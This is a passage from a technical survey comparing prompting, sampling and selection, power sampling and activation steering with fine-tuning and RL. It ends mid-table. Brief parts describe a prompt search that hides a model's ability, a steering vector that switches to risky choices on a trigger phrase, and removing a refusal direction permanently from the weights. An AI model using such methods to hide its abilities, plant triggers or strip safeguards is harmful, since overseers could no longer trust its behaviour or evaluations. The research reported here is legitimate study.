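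The required prompts can also be extremely long. In the 2024 paper, the prefix length that guarantees an error of at most ε grows as ε to the power −(10 + 14m + 4m²), where m is the dimension of the sphere. For m = 8, the smallest case the theorem covers, halving the error multiplies this length by 2^378, or more than 10^113. That length is sufficient, but a shorter prefix might also work. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* proves a lower bound for one-layer transformers, showing that the number of soft tokens needed to memorise any dataset grows exponentially with both the input size and the required precision.

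With ordinary weights, a longer prompt may not help at all. For a given single-layer transformer, Wang and colleagues construct simple datasets that it cannot memorise with a prompt of any length. They also show that the number of trainable parameters needed to memorise n examples grows at least in proportion to n for prompts and at most in proportion to n for LoRA. These bounds do not prove that LoRA needs fewer parameters.

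When a soft prompt gets a model to do a task, testers can't conclude that the model had already learned it. Hsu and Lai (2026) prove in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that soft prompts can make even a one-layer attention network with random, untrained weights approximate any function in a broad class of smooth ones. Genewein and colleagues found something similar in practice. A soft prompt brought their untrained transformer close to the optimum on the two-coin task, though only for sequences about as long as those used in tuning. An untrained network has learned nothing, so the prompt's vectors must have supplied what was specific to the task.

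Success with a soft prompt is weaker evidence of a latent capability than success with a written prompt, because a soft prompt can hold far more information. A hundred soft tokens of 4,096 numbers, stored at 32 bits each, take up 1.6 megabytes. A hundred written tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 carry at most about 1,500 bits, or less than 200 bytes.

### The limits of written prompts

Written prompts can hold only a little information, which limits what they can do. A test of 1,000 four-option questions has 2^2000 possible answer keys, but there are only about 2^1497 prompts of 100 tokens. So for any model, no 100-token prompt can produce most of the answer keys. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (a "hard" prompt is made of real tokens). For some sets of questions, every transformer has at least one set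 of answers that no prompt of reasonable length can produce. Real tasks are far more regular than a random answer key, so this limit matters most when a prompt has to carry arbitrary information, such as a list of new facts.

Yu and colleagues also prove that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, which means that no known method is both fast and guaranteed to succeed. They find that a prompt much shorter than the required answers usually does not make a failing model succeed. A prompt much longer than the answers tends to outweigh the question, so the model gives the same answer to every question of the same length with the same last token. They recommend making the prompt's length proportional to the length of the answers, and tuning it on more examples than it has tokens so that it also works on new examples.

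### Searching for instructions, compared with reinforcement learning

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence on how much these limits matter in a language model with billions of parameters. It compares RL with a search over written instructions. The search program, also called GEPA, runs the current prompt on three training examples and collects the model's reasoning, its scores and written feedback on what went wrong. A language model reads these and proposes a new instruction. If the new instruction scores better on the same three examples, GEPA tests it on a validation set. GEPA keeps every prompt that is the best so far on at least one validation example and draws from this pool for the next round, so that the search doesn't fix on one early success.

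The RL method was GRPO, which rewards each attempt by comparing it with other attempts at the same problem. It trained a rank-16 LoRA on 24,000 attempts per task. The researchers also ran MIPROv2, an older prompt optimiser that chooses both instructions and worked examples. All the methods used Qwen3-8B.

| Task | Untuned | RL (GRPO) | Examples and instructions (MIPROv2) | Instructions (GEPA) | GEPA's attempts |
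|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that need several articles | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer: finding the articles behind a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench: obeying exact output rules | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA: getting outside help without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
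| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,937 |

GEPA's large wins over RL came on the two retrieval tasks, where much of what the model lacked was a sensible procedure that can be put into words. One of its HotpotQA instructions, written for another model, is to use the second search to look for whatever the first one missed instead of just rephrasing the question. The mathematics results are much closer. GEPA leads by less than one question on LiveBench-Math. RL won on the AIME by six points, but that margin is 9 attempts out of 150, on only 30 problems.

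Several features of the comparison favour GEPA. RL gained one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench, which suggests that it had hardly begun to work. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of attempts. GEPA also had more information. On the retrieval tasks, its feedback listed the articles the model had failed to find, while GRPO received only a score. The experiment therefore shows that a written instruction can make better use of a few thousand attempts and detailed feedback, but not how well RL would have done with ten times the budget.

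Training only a LoRA probably doesn't explain why RL did worse than GEPA. When Agrawal and colleagues repeated the comparison with all of the model's parameters trainable, GEPA led by a similar margin. But they tested only one task, a shortened version of HoVer with two searches.

GEPA raised the average over the same six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2 on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, a closed model on which RL was not run. The prompts it had found for Qwen3-8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average to 62.0. An instruction that helps two unrelated models probably describes the task well rather than exploiting a quirk of one of them.

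GEPA's instructions do not follow the advice of Yu and colleagues. Its HotpotQA instruction uses more than 400 words, even abridged, to get the model to produce one short search query, and it has more tokens than GEPA had training examples (150). GEPA still raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score on that task from 38% to 69%. The theorems cover arbitrary strings of tokens, and sensible English instructions are a tiny and unusually well-behaved fraction of those.

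A prompt can also hide an ability. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, looking for an instruction that would lower scores while still stating the task correctly. The one they found only mixed trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into the usual directions, but it cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on the AIME from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with the placeholder text from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

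### Worked examples, compared with training on them

Anyone with a few hundred solved examples can put them in the prompt or train on them. MIPROv2 and GRPO used the same training sets, so their results give a rough comparison, although MIPROv2 puts only a handful of examples in each prompt and GRPO learns from the model's own attempts. MIPROv2 scored 12 points higher than GRPO on HotpotQA and 9 points higher on HoVer. On the AIME it scored 18 points lower than GRPO and 7 points lower than the untuned model, so the examples, or the instructions that came with them, lowered the model's score.

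The Bayesian account suggests that adding examples should help when the target is a single task that pretraining covered. Each example raises the probability the model assigns to that task, and performance should approach the best the weights allow. More examples can make predictions worse when the target is a mixture. If someone samples many flips from both coins and pastes them into one prompt, the prompt will contain about as many heads as tails. After 50 of each, the model treats the coin as nearly fair, so five more heads raise its predicted probability of heads to only 0.52, when the right answer is 0.80. Training on the same flips as separate sequences teaches the model that there are two kinds of coin.

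Whether a prompt can also teach this depends on pretraining. Genewein and colleagues prove that if pretraining included sequences made of many separate segments, all drawn from the same mixture, then a long enough prompt of such segments can teach it. Ordinary text contains many lists, tables and exercises with a similar structure, which may be why language models handle varied examples better than the coin networks would.

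Petrov and colleagues are more pessimistic about what examples can add. Based on their theory, they expect that a model would fail to translate into a language it had never seen, even with many translated sentence pairs in the prompt, but they did not test this. They are more hopeful about tasks that an algorithm can solve, because other researchers have shown that transformers can fit simple linear models to the examples in a prompt with no change to the weights.

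Training may teach a model the examples without the rule behind them. Genewein and colleagues cite several comparisons, including a controlled study by Lampinen and colleagues (2025), as evidence that language models typically generalise more flexibly from examples in the prompt than from the same material in training. They also suggest a middle course, which is to train a soft prompt on a large set of examples. This would leave the weights unchanged and take up much less of the input than the examples themselves.

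Bornschein and colleagues (2023) propose starting with examples in the prompt and switching to training once there are enough of them. To decide when to switch, one goes through the examples in order and records how well each method predicts the next one before seeing it. Training becomes the better choice once it predicts the next example more accurately than prompting does.

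## Sampling and selection: getting better answers from unchanged weights

If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, a user who can identify the correct attempt doesn't need a better prompt or more training. Identifying it is the hard part, and for this the user can rely on a checker, a vote among the answers, or the probabilities the model assigned to the answers.

### Choosing with a checker

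With a perfect checker, the success rate of best-of-N equals pass@N. At a 10% success rate per attempt, 22 attempts give 1 − 0.9^22, or about 90%, and 44 give 99%. At 1%, it takes 230 attempts to reach 90%.

Most checkers, such as a set of unit tests or a second language model, sometimes accept a wrong answer. Suppose a checker accepts correct answers with probability T and wrong ones with probability F. If p is the success rate per attempt, each attempt passes the checker with probability s = pT + (1 − p)F. A user who returns the first answer to pass, out of at most N, succeeds with probability

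(pT/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

More attempts bring the second factor closer to 1 but don't change the first, so their product cannot exceed pT/s. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) argued that false positives impose such a limit at any budget, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the formula for it. The table compares a perfect checker with one that accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, when each attempt has a 10% chance of being correct.

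| Attempts | Perfect checker | Checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 19% |
| 5 | 41% | 37% |
| 22 | 90% | 67% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 69% |

The checkers look equally good with one or two attempts, so a trial that small won't show the ceiling. The ceiling is also much lower on harder problems. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, accuracy with the same imperfect checker can never exceed 17%.

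Stroebl and colleagues studied HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of programming problems whose unit tests miss some errors. They found a strong correlation between a model's accuracy on single attempts and its rate of false positives, and concluded that no amount of resampling lets a weak model match one attempt by a sufficiently strong one. When false positives were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

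Running an unreliable checker several times and taking the majority verdict doesn't always help. In a worked example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* with a 40% success rate, doing this lowers the ceiling from 56% to 50%. If the checker accepts a particular wrong answer more often than not, the majority verdict will accept it almost every time.

### Majority voting

Voting requires only that a program can compare the answers; it needs no checker. The correct answer wins if it gets more votes than any other answer, even if that is less than half the total. If it turns up in 30% of attempts and no wrong answer turns up in more than 10%, a large enough vote will almost always return it. But if one wrong answer turns up in 40% of attempts, a large vote will almost always return that instead, and accuracy falls from 30% for a single attempt to nearly zero.

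Majority voting can help on some questions and hurt on others without changing the average score. For example, if a model gets one yes-or-no question right in 60% of attempts and another in 40%, a vote over 25 attempts raises accuracy on the first to 85% and lowers it on the second to 15%, so the average stays at 50%.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting lowers a model's accuracy on individual questions, using GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. With 64 samples per question, voting lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on 56.6% of the questions, even though its average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9%. Llama-3-8B lost accuracy on 65.7% of the questions, while its average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%. The largest loss was 47 points, but many must be small, since accuracy can fall by at most five points on a question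 that a model gets right 5% of the time.

Even on the questions where Qwen's samples agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that turning on a model's reasoning mode made two wrong answers more likely to match in all ten comparisons. Giving more weight to confident answers did not help either, as none of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model beat a plain vote after correction for the number of tests.

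*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that a good checker can select a correct answer that is too rare to win a vote. If the checker is poor, it can replace a correct majority answer with a wrong one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts these gains and losses separately, because overall accuracy shows only the difference between them.

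### Sharpening whole answers

Karan and Du (2025) proposed *power sampling* in *Reasoning with Sampling*. The method needs no checker or vote. It aims to draw each complete answer x with probability proportional to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the product of the model's probabilities for the answer's tokens and α is greater than 1. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

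Lowering the temperature to 1/α applies the same power to each token separately, which gives a different result. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary model that has to add 2 and 2. The model starts by either planning, with probability 0.4, or guessing, with probability 0.6. It answers 4 with probability 0.95 after planning and 0.55 after guessing, and otherwise answers 5.

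| Complete answer | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 1/4 | Power sampling, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then 4 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Plan, then 5 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Guess, then 4 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Guess, then 5 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Total for the correct answer | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

The low temperature raises the chance of guessing from 0.60 to 0.84, because guessing is the more probable token at the first step and the tokens that follow aren't taken into account. Power sampling compares complete answers. The probability of guessing is split between two endings, while nearly all the probability of planning is on one, which is the most probable of the four answers.

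To turn p(x)^α into actual probabilities, one would have to divide by its sum over every possible answer, which is far too large to compute. The sum cancels when comparing two answers, though, and Karan and Du exploit this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a Markov chain method that repeatedly proposes a change and then keeps or rejects it:

1. Write a block of 192 tokens at temperature 1/4.
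2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far and rewrite everything from there to the end of the block, also at temperature 1/4.
3. Keep the new version with probability r, or with certainty if r is above 1. Otherwise go back to the old one. Here r = [p(new)/p(old)]^4 × q(old)/q(new), where q is the chance that the rewriting step would produce that version from the other.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 ten times, then add the next block, up to a limit of 16 blocks.

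The q terms correct for versions that the rewriting step produces too readily. If both versions were equally easy to produce, a new version half as probable as the old one would be accepted one time in sixteen. The chain would converge on the target distribution with unlimited steps, but ten steps per block only approximate it. On mathematics problems, this method generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

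### Results against an RL-trained model

Karan and Du compared power sampling with models trained by GRPO on competition mathematics. They tested both on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, and on HumanEval, which tests programming, a skill this RL training did not cover. Scores are the percentage of problems answered correctly, with one final answer per problem.

| Benchmark and model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | RL (GRPO) |
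|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| MATH500, Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| HumanEval, Phi-3.5-mini | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Power sampling came within four points of RL on MATH500 for both Qwen models and beat it on HumanEval. Its answers were also more varied, so it did better than RL when Karan and Du allowed several attempts per problem.

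Much of the improvement comes from the lower temperature alone, which accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained by Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. The biggest win over RL, on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, is due more to the RL run than to the sampling method, because RL barely improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse. The two Qwen models have identical scores for ordinary sampling on HumanEval, and also on GPQA (27.8%), which looks like a copying error.

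### A test on harder problems

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran power sampling on Qwen3-4B-Base with α = 4, 16 blocks and ten steps per block. They compared it with a copy they had trained with GRPO. Their ordinary sampling used a temperature of 0.6, and they also tried greedy decoding (a temperature of zero).

| Benchmark | Greedy | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | RL |
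|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18% of the gap between ordinary sampling and RL, compared with 61% of the gap between low-temperature sampling and RL in Karan and Du's results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Zhang and colleagues' RL run was more effective, which accounts for some of the difference. Over eight runs, power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once, and ordinary sampling solved 408. Power sampling solved only two problems that ordinary sampling did not, so it mostly made the model more reliable on problems the model could already solve.

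On the AIME, power sampling brought no consistent gain. The greedy scores come from a single run, so the 16.7% on AIME 2024 is five correct answers out of 30 and deserves little weight. Power sampling and ordinary sampling each had eight runs on AIME 2024, and differed by one correct answer in 240. For Qwen3-8B-Base, power sampling lowered the score from 20.0% to 16.7% on AIME 2024 and from 20.8% to 20.4% on AIME 2025.

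All of these runs had a limit of 8,192 tokens. On the AIME, the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% under ordinary sampling to 22.4% under power sampling, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is highly predictable, so a method that favours probable text may well encourage it. The set-up may also have put power sampling at a disadvantage. It divided the 8,192 tokens into sixteen blocks of 512, whereas Karan and Du's experiments used blocks of 192, with the same ten steps to improve each block. More steps might have helped, but would have taken more compute. By contrast, using the RL model's preferred token at about 4% of positions recovered roughly 90% of that model's gain on the AIME.

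### Why power sampling helps when it does

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that the practical samplers never reach their target distribution. In their tests, the Markov chain at high α behaved almost like a hill climber, accepting a rewrite when it was more probable and otherwise keeping the current text. If they are right, simpler ways of picking probable text should work about as well.

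On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, low-temperature sampling scored 63.1%, and Power-SMC, a later sampler that maintains a population of partial answers, scored 70.6%. Generating several complete answers and choosing the one with the highest average log-probability per token scored 67.2%. Running 16 answers in parallel and copying the four most probable every 64 tokens scored 70.0%, nearly all of Power-SMC's gain over low-temperature sampling.

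Talwar and colleagues also trained a LoRA to match the power distribution more faithfully. With it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 78.4% on MATH500, compared with 75.4% at low temperature. But on Phi-3.5-mini the LoRA did worse than Power-SMC, and with the LoRA the Qwen base model collapsed into very short answers.

The collapse happens because each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1. A ten-token answer with probability 0.9 per token has a total probability of 0.35, while a hundred-token answer with 0.98 per token has 0.13. The short answer is 2.6 times as probable, even though each of its tokens is less probable. Raising both totals to the fourth power makes it 48 times as probable. The usual samplers avoid the collapse because they don't approximate their target distribution closely enough to reach it.

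Ji and colleagues' sampler is designed to sample from the same distribution without a Markov chain. At each step, it takes the eight most probable continuations, generates eight short look-aheads from each, and gives more weight to continuations whose look-aheads are probable. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scored 75.8% and took 0.22 minutes per problem, compared with 74.8% and 2.5 minutes for the Markov chain. With Qwen2.5-32B, it scored 74.8%, compared with 68.2% for low-temperature sampling. But in the same experiments, a plain vote over 16 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 78.9%, higher than both power samplers and about the same as a single answer from the RL model. With Qwen2.5-7B, the vote scored 67.0%, lower than the 70.8% for Ji and colleagues' sampler.

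### The same distribution from training

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, show that power sampling has an exact counterpart in RL. Ideal RL with a drift penalty of strength β makes an answer's probability proportional to p(x) · e^(R/β). If the reward R is the base model's own log-probability, log p(x), this becomes

p(x) · p(x)^(1/β) = p(x)^(1 + 1/β).

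That is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β, so α = 4 corresponds to β = 1/3. Such training rewards probable answers, whether or not they are correct. Tomihari and Sato prove that as α increases, expected accuracy changes at a rate equal to the covariance between correctness and log-probability. Sharpening therefore helps on problems where the more probable answers tend to be right and hurts where they tend to be wrong. When they applied power sampling to a network with random weights as a control, its answers became more probable, but none were correct.

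Training can also build the gain from sampling into the weights. Tomihari and Sato ran power sampling on 500 training problems and used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the resulting answers. On MATH500, the fine-tuned model scored 72.2% at low temperature, compared with 68.3% for the original at low temperature and 71.4% for the original with power sampling. *Sharpen Without Search* reports a similar result. Sampling sixteen candidates per question added 12.4 points to the score of a model without this training, while training towards the power distribution added 11.6 points with a single answer per question. In both cases the sharpening itself needed no outside solutions, so the weight change elicited what the model could already do, with the extra computing done in advance.

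### Combining sharpening with a vote

Sharpening a model's output distribution can make a majority vote pick the wrong answer. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer by three different lines of reasoning, each with probability 0.2, and a wrong answer by one line with probability 0.4. The correct answer has 60% of the probability, so it wins a vote over many samples. Raising each line's probability to the fourth power and renormalizing leaves the correct answer with about 16%, so it loses.

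Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found this kind of damage in models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. They drew eight answers per problem and weighted each vote as power sampling would, with α = 4. Scores fell in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. In the worst case, a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on olympiad-level mathematics, accuracy dropped from 34.1% with an equal vote to 15.7%, below the 21.5% the model scored with a single answer.

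Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, instead add up the probability of all the lines of reasoning that lead to each final answer, then sharpen the totals. In the example above, this raises the probability of the correct answer from 60% to 84%. They report better results than standard power sampling on mathematics and programming, in a small fraction of the time.

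### When selection is enough

Selection works when correct answers occur often enough in the samples and the user has a way to recognise them. A user can test these conditions separately on problems with known answers. For example, Zhang and colleagues report results for Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems. Ordinary sampling was right in 10.0% of attempts. With 16 attempts per problem, 36 problems (30.0%) had at least one correct answer, but a vote among the answers got only 20 problems right (16.7%).

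A perfect checker would therefore have solved 16 more problems than the vote from the same samples. The other 84 problems had no correct answer among their 16 attempts, so no checker or vote could have solved them. Solving them would have required more attempts, a better prompt or a change to the model. The RL-trained copy averaged 19.3% per attempt, so voting closed about 70% of the gap to a single RL answer, but used 16 times as many answers. Voting over 16 of the RL-trained copy's answers raised its score to 25.8%.

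## Steering: what a change to activations can replace

Steering changes a model's activations, so it requires access to the model's internals. It can change the answers the model gives, while voting and checking can only choose among them. Steering can sometimes replace fine-tuning, mostly when every input needs roughly the same change to the activations.

### Making a vector and applying it

The first version of the method, Activation Addition (2023), subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for another, such as "Hate" from "Love". Any two prompts also differ in ways unrelated to the intended concept, so Contrastive Activation Addition (2024) averages the differences over many pairs, which Ostermann and colleagues describe as more robust.

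Researchers now generate the pairs automatically. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) describes a procedure in which a language model uses a trait's definition to write pairs of instructions, one to show the trait and one to suppress it. Combining five pairs with twenty questions gives 100 differences per layer.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, made vectors for 36 writing traits in this way. For each trait they computed

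v = (average activation over answers with the trait) − (average activation over answers without it).

If formal answers average 3 on one coordinate and informal answers average 1, and the two averages are equal on every other coordinate, then v is 2 on that coordinate and 0 elsewhere.

A vector made by simple subtraction still needs some tuning against a scorer, because the subtraction doesn't determine which layer to steer or how strongly. Subbiah and colleagues tried layers 16 and 20 with strengths from 1 to 5, then refined the best strength in steps of 0.1. They kept the setting that expressed the trait most while a judge model still rated the text at least 75 out of 100 for coherence, since steering too strongly produces nonsense.

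Most methods steer every generated token, but Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered only the last token of the prompt in models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. This often kept much of the effect on behaviour and did less harm to accuracy on other tasks. In one example, the steered model began with "Sorry" and then refused the request without further steering.

### A vector as a change of bias

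A linear layer turns an activation h into Wh + b, where W is a weight matrix and b is a fixed vector called the bias. Adding a steering vector v with strength m gives

Wh + b + mv = Wh + (b + mv).

The steered layer is therefore an ordinary layer with a different bias. Saving the new bias would make the steering permanent, with exactly the same effect as adding the vector at every token. Some models have no bias in these layers, but adding one is easy.

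*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to put steering, LoRA and fine-tuning into one formula. Changing the matrix by ΔW shifts the output by ΔW·h, which depends on the input h. In a rank-1 LoRA, the shift is (a·h)u, where u is a fixed direction and a·h measures how strongly the input points along a. The output shifts by 2u when a·h = 2, stays the same when a·h = 0, and shifts by −u when a·h = −1. A steering vector would shift the output by the same amount in all three cases. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, it has 4,096 parameters, compared with 262,144 for a rank-32 LoRA.

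In some kinds of steering, the change to the activations depends on the input. To suppress a behaviour such as refusal, researchers can remove a direction d of length 1 by replacing each activation h with h − d(d·h). An activation with no component along d stays the same. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) shows how to build this into the weights exactly, by replacing the matrix W that produces the activations with W − dd^T W. Researchers can also strengthen a feature by multiplying the component along d, but unlike adding a vector, this can't introduce a feature that is absent.

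A fixed vector adds the same change to the activations for every input, but later layers process that change together with the input, so the final effect can vary. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained a vector for Gemma 3 12B that made the model choose risky options when a trigger phrase was in the prompt and safe ones otherwise. The same vector, always added to the last token before the answer, worked on nearly all new examples of the same kind. Preliminary evidence in the paper suggests that the vector changes what the last token attends to, which lets the trigger have an effect. A fixed vector can apparently produce conditional behaviour if the model can already detect the condition.

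Xu, Wu and colleagues also compared how vectors, LoRA and direct weight updates behave as their strength grows, using Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They measured the log-odds of the wanted answer against an opposite answer to the same question. The log-odds rose roughly in a straight line and then levelled off, with similar curves for all three methods. But a single vector should be enough to shift a preference between two opposites, so the similar curves don't show that a vector can match a weight change when different inputs need different corrections.

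### What steering and weight changes can express

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, treat fine-tuning as the target and ask where steering would have to act to reproduce it. Each layer, or block, of a transformer has an attention step followed by a small network called an MLP, which processes each token separately. Skip connections carry the input of each step around it and add it to the output. In most current models the MLP computes

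MLP(h) = D[φ(Gh) ⊙ Uh],

where G, U and D are weight matrices, φ is a simple non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. Call the part in brackets z. Small changes to the three matrices shift the output by approximately

ΔD·z + D[φ′(Gh) ⊙ Uh ⊙ (ΔG·h) + φ(Gh) ⊙ (ΔU·h)].

This is a first-order comparison, which means that it ignores products of small changes. Steering the MLP's input by Δh instead shifts the output by approximately

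D[φ′(Gh) ⊙ Uh ⊙ (G·Δh) + φ(Gh) ⊙ (U·Δh)].

The expressions have the same form except for ΔD·z, which has no counterpart when steering comes before the MLP. Steering after the MLP can supply this term by adding it directly to the output. The other terms match less closely than their form suggests, because a single Δh has to replace both ΔG·h and ΔU·h and vary with the input as they do.

Steering the MLP's output still misses changes that fine-tuning makes to attention, because their effects also travel around the MLP through the skip connection. In a Llama 3.2 model, the MLP's output was only 40–70% as large as the output of the whole block. Adila and colleagues therefore steer after the skip connection is added to the MLP's output, where they can adjust everything that passes to the next layer. The ideal shift at that point is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the original one. This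 shift differs from input to input, so the question is whether a simple formula can approximate it.

They also prove that steering and weight changes can express different functions. Suppose a block outputs x + F(x), where x comes through the skip connection and F(x) from the MLP. Fine-tuning the MLP's output matrix can rescale or redirect F(x) without changing x. Steering with a matrix after the block acts on the sum, so it has to apply the same transformation to x and F(x).

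In the paper's two-dimensional example, x and F(x) both lie on the first axis, and F(x) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The table shows this example for two inputs, and the letters a to f stand for trainable numbers.

| | Output for x = 2 | Output for x = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original block | (4, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| Fine-tuning the MLP's output | (2 + 2a, 2b) | (−2, 0) |
| Steering with a matrix | (4c, 4d) | (−2c, −2d) |
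| Adding a fixed vector | (4 + e, f) | (−2 + e, f) |

A steering matrix can halve both outputs, but fine-tuning can't, because it doesn't affect the output for x = −2. Fine-tuning can raise the first output to (10, 0) without changing the other, which a steering matrix can't do. A fixed vector can't make either change, because it always moves both outputs by the same amount.

The model needs both fine-tuning and steering to output F(x) alone, as (2, 0) and (0, 0). Fine-tuning copies F(x) onto the second axis, and the steering matrix then moves it back to the first axis and discards everything else.

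The restrictions are milder in a real model. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so x and F(x) rarely lie on the same line, and fine-tuning can also change the layers before and after. Training the weights and a change to activations together added little. Adila and colleagues made the two changes act in separate directions, because otherwise they learned much the same thing. This combination was best or joint best in five of nine pairings of model and task, but never by more than 0.6 percentage points.

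### Steering that has to be trained

For their main results, Adila and colleagues replace the fixed vector with a small trained adapter after every block:

h + W2·φ(W1·h).

W1 reduces the activation to eight numbers and W2 expands them again, so the shift depends on the input. On models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the adapter's average accuracy over six tasks differed from that of full fine-tuning by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points, with about 0.04% as many trained parameters. LoRA trained roughly ten times as many parameters as the adapter, and did worse on the 1-billion-parameter models but better on Qwen3 4B.

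This steering is a form of training, because the researchers fitted W1 and W2 to labelled examples. The adapter is in effect a thin extra layer and can't be made by subtracting one average from another.

The same experiments included a version with one trained, fixed vector per layer. Judging by its scores on the individual tasks, it trailed full fine-tuning by 1.4 to 4.7 points on average. The largest gap was on ListOps, which asks for the result of long, nested operations on lists of numbers. With Qwen3 4B, full fine-tuning scored 77.1%, the adapter 74.0% and the fixed vectors 65.3%. An adapter that reduced the activation to a single number scored 63.6%, so the adapter needed to use several directions as well as depend on the input.

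Adila and colleagues note that their theory covers only small changes, and that they can't separate the benefit of steering after the block from the benefit of steering at every layer. Trained fixed vectors do better on some mathematical tasks, where *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) found that they performed close to full RL training for most models.

### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning on the same behaviour

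*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these routes using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The task was to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated instructions. Each model layer was tested on 500 concepts, with up to 144 training examples for each concept. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three scores, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

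| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 |
| Trained low-rank change to activations (LoReFT) | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| Single trained direction (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 |
| Direction from a sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

LoReFT did better than LoRA without changing the weights, so changing activations was not a handicap in itself. Trained changes did much better than steering with the simple difference between average activations. That difference was still one of the best ways to detect a concept in a text, so a direction that tracks a concept well can evidently be a poor one for steering.

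Sparse autoencoders break activations down into thousands of candidate directions, and how well steering with them works depends on how researchers choose among the candidates. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to help choose and label the directions, and came close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark.

Many AxBench concepts are tied to particular words, which may put steering at a disadvantage. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* by asking for traits at three levels of detail. For autonomy, the broadest request is to show an independent attitude, the next is to express it through self-directed choices, and the narrowest is to use the exact word "self-authored". The table gives scores out of 4 for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over personality, sentiment and language features.

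| | Broad trait | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
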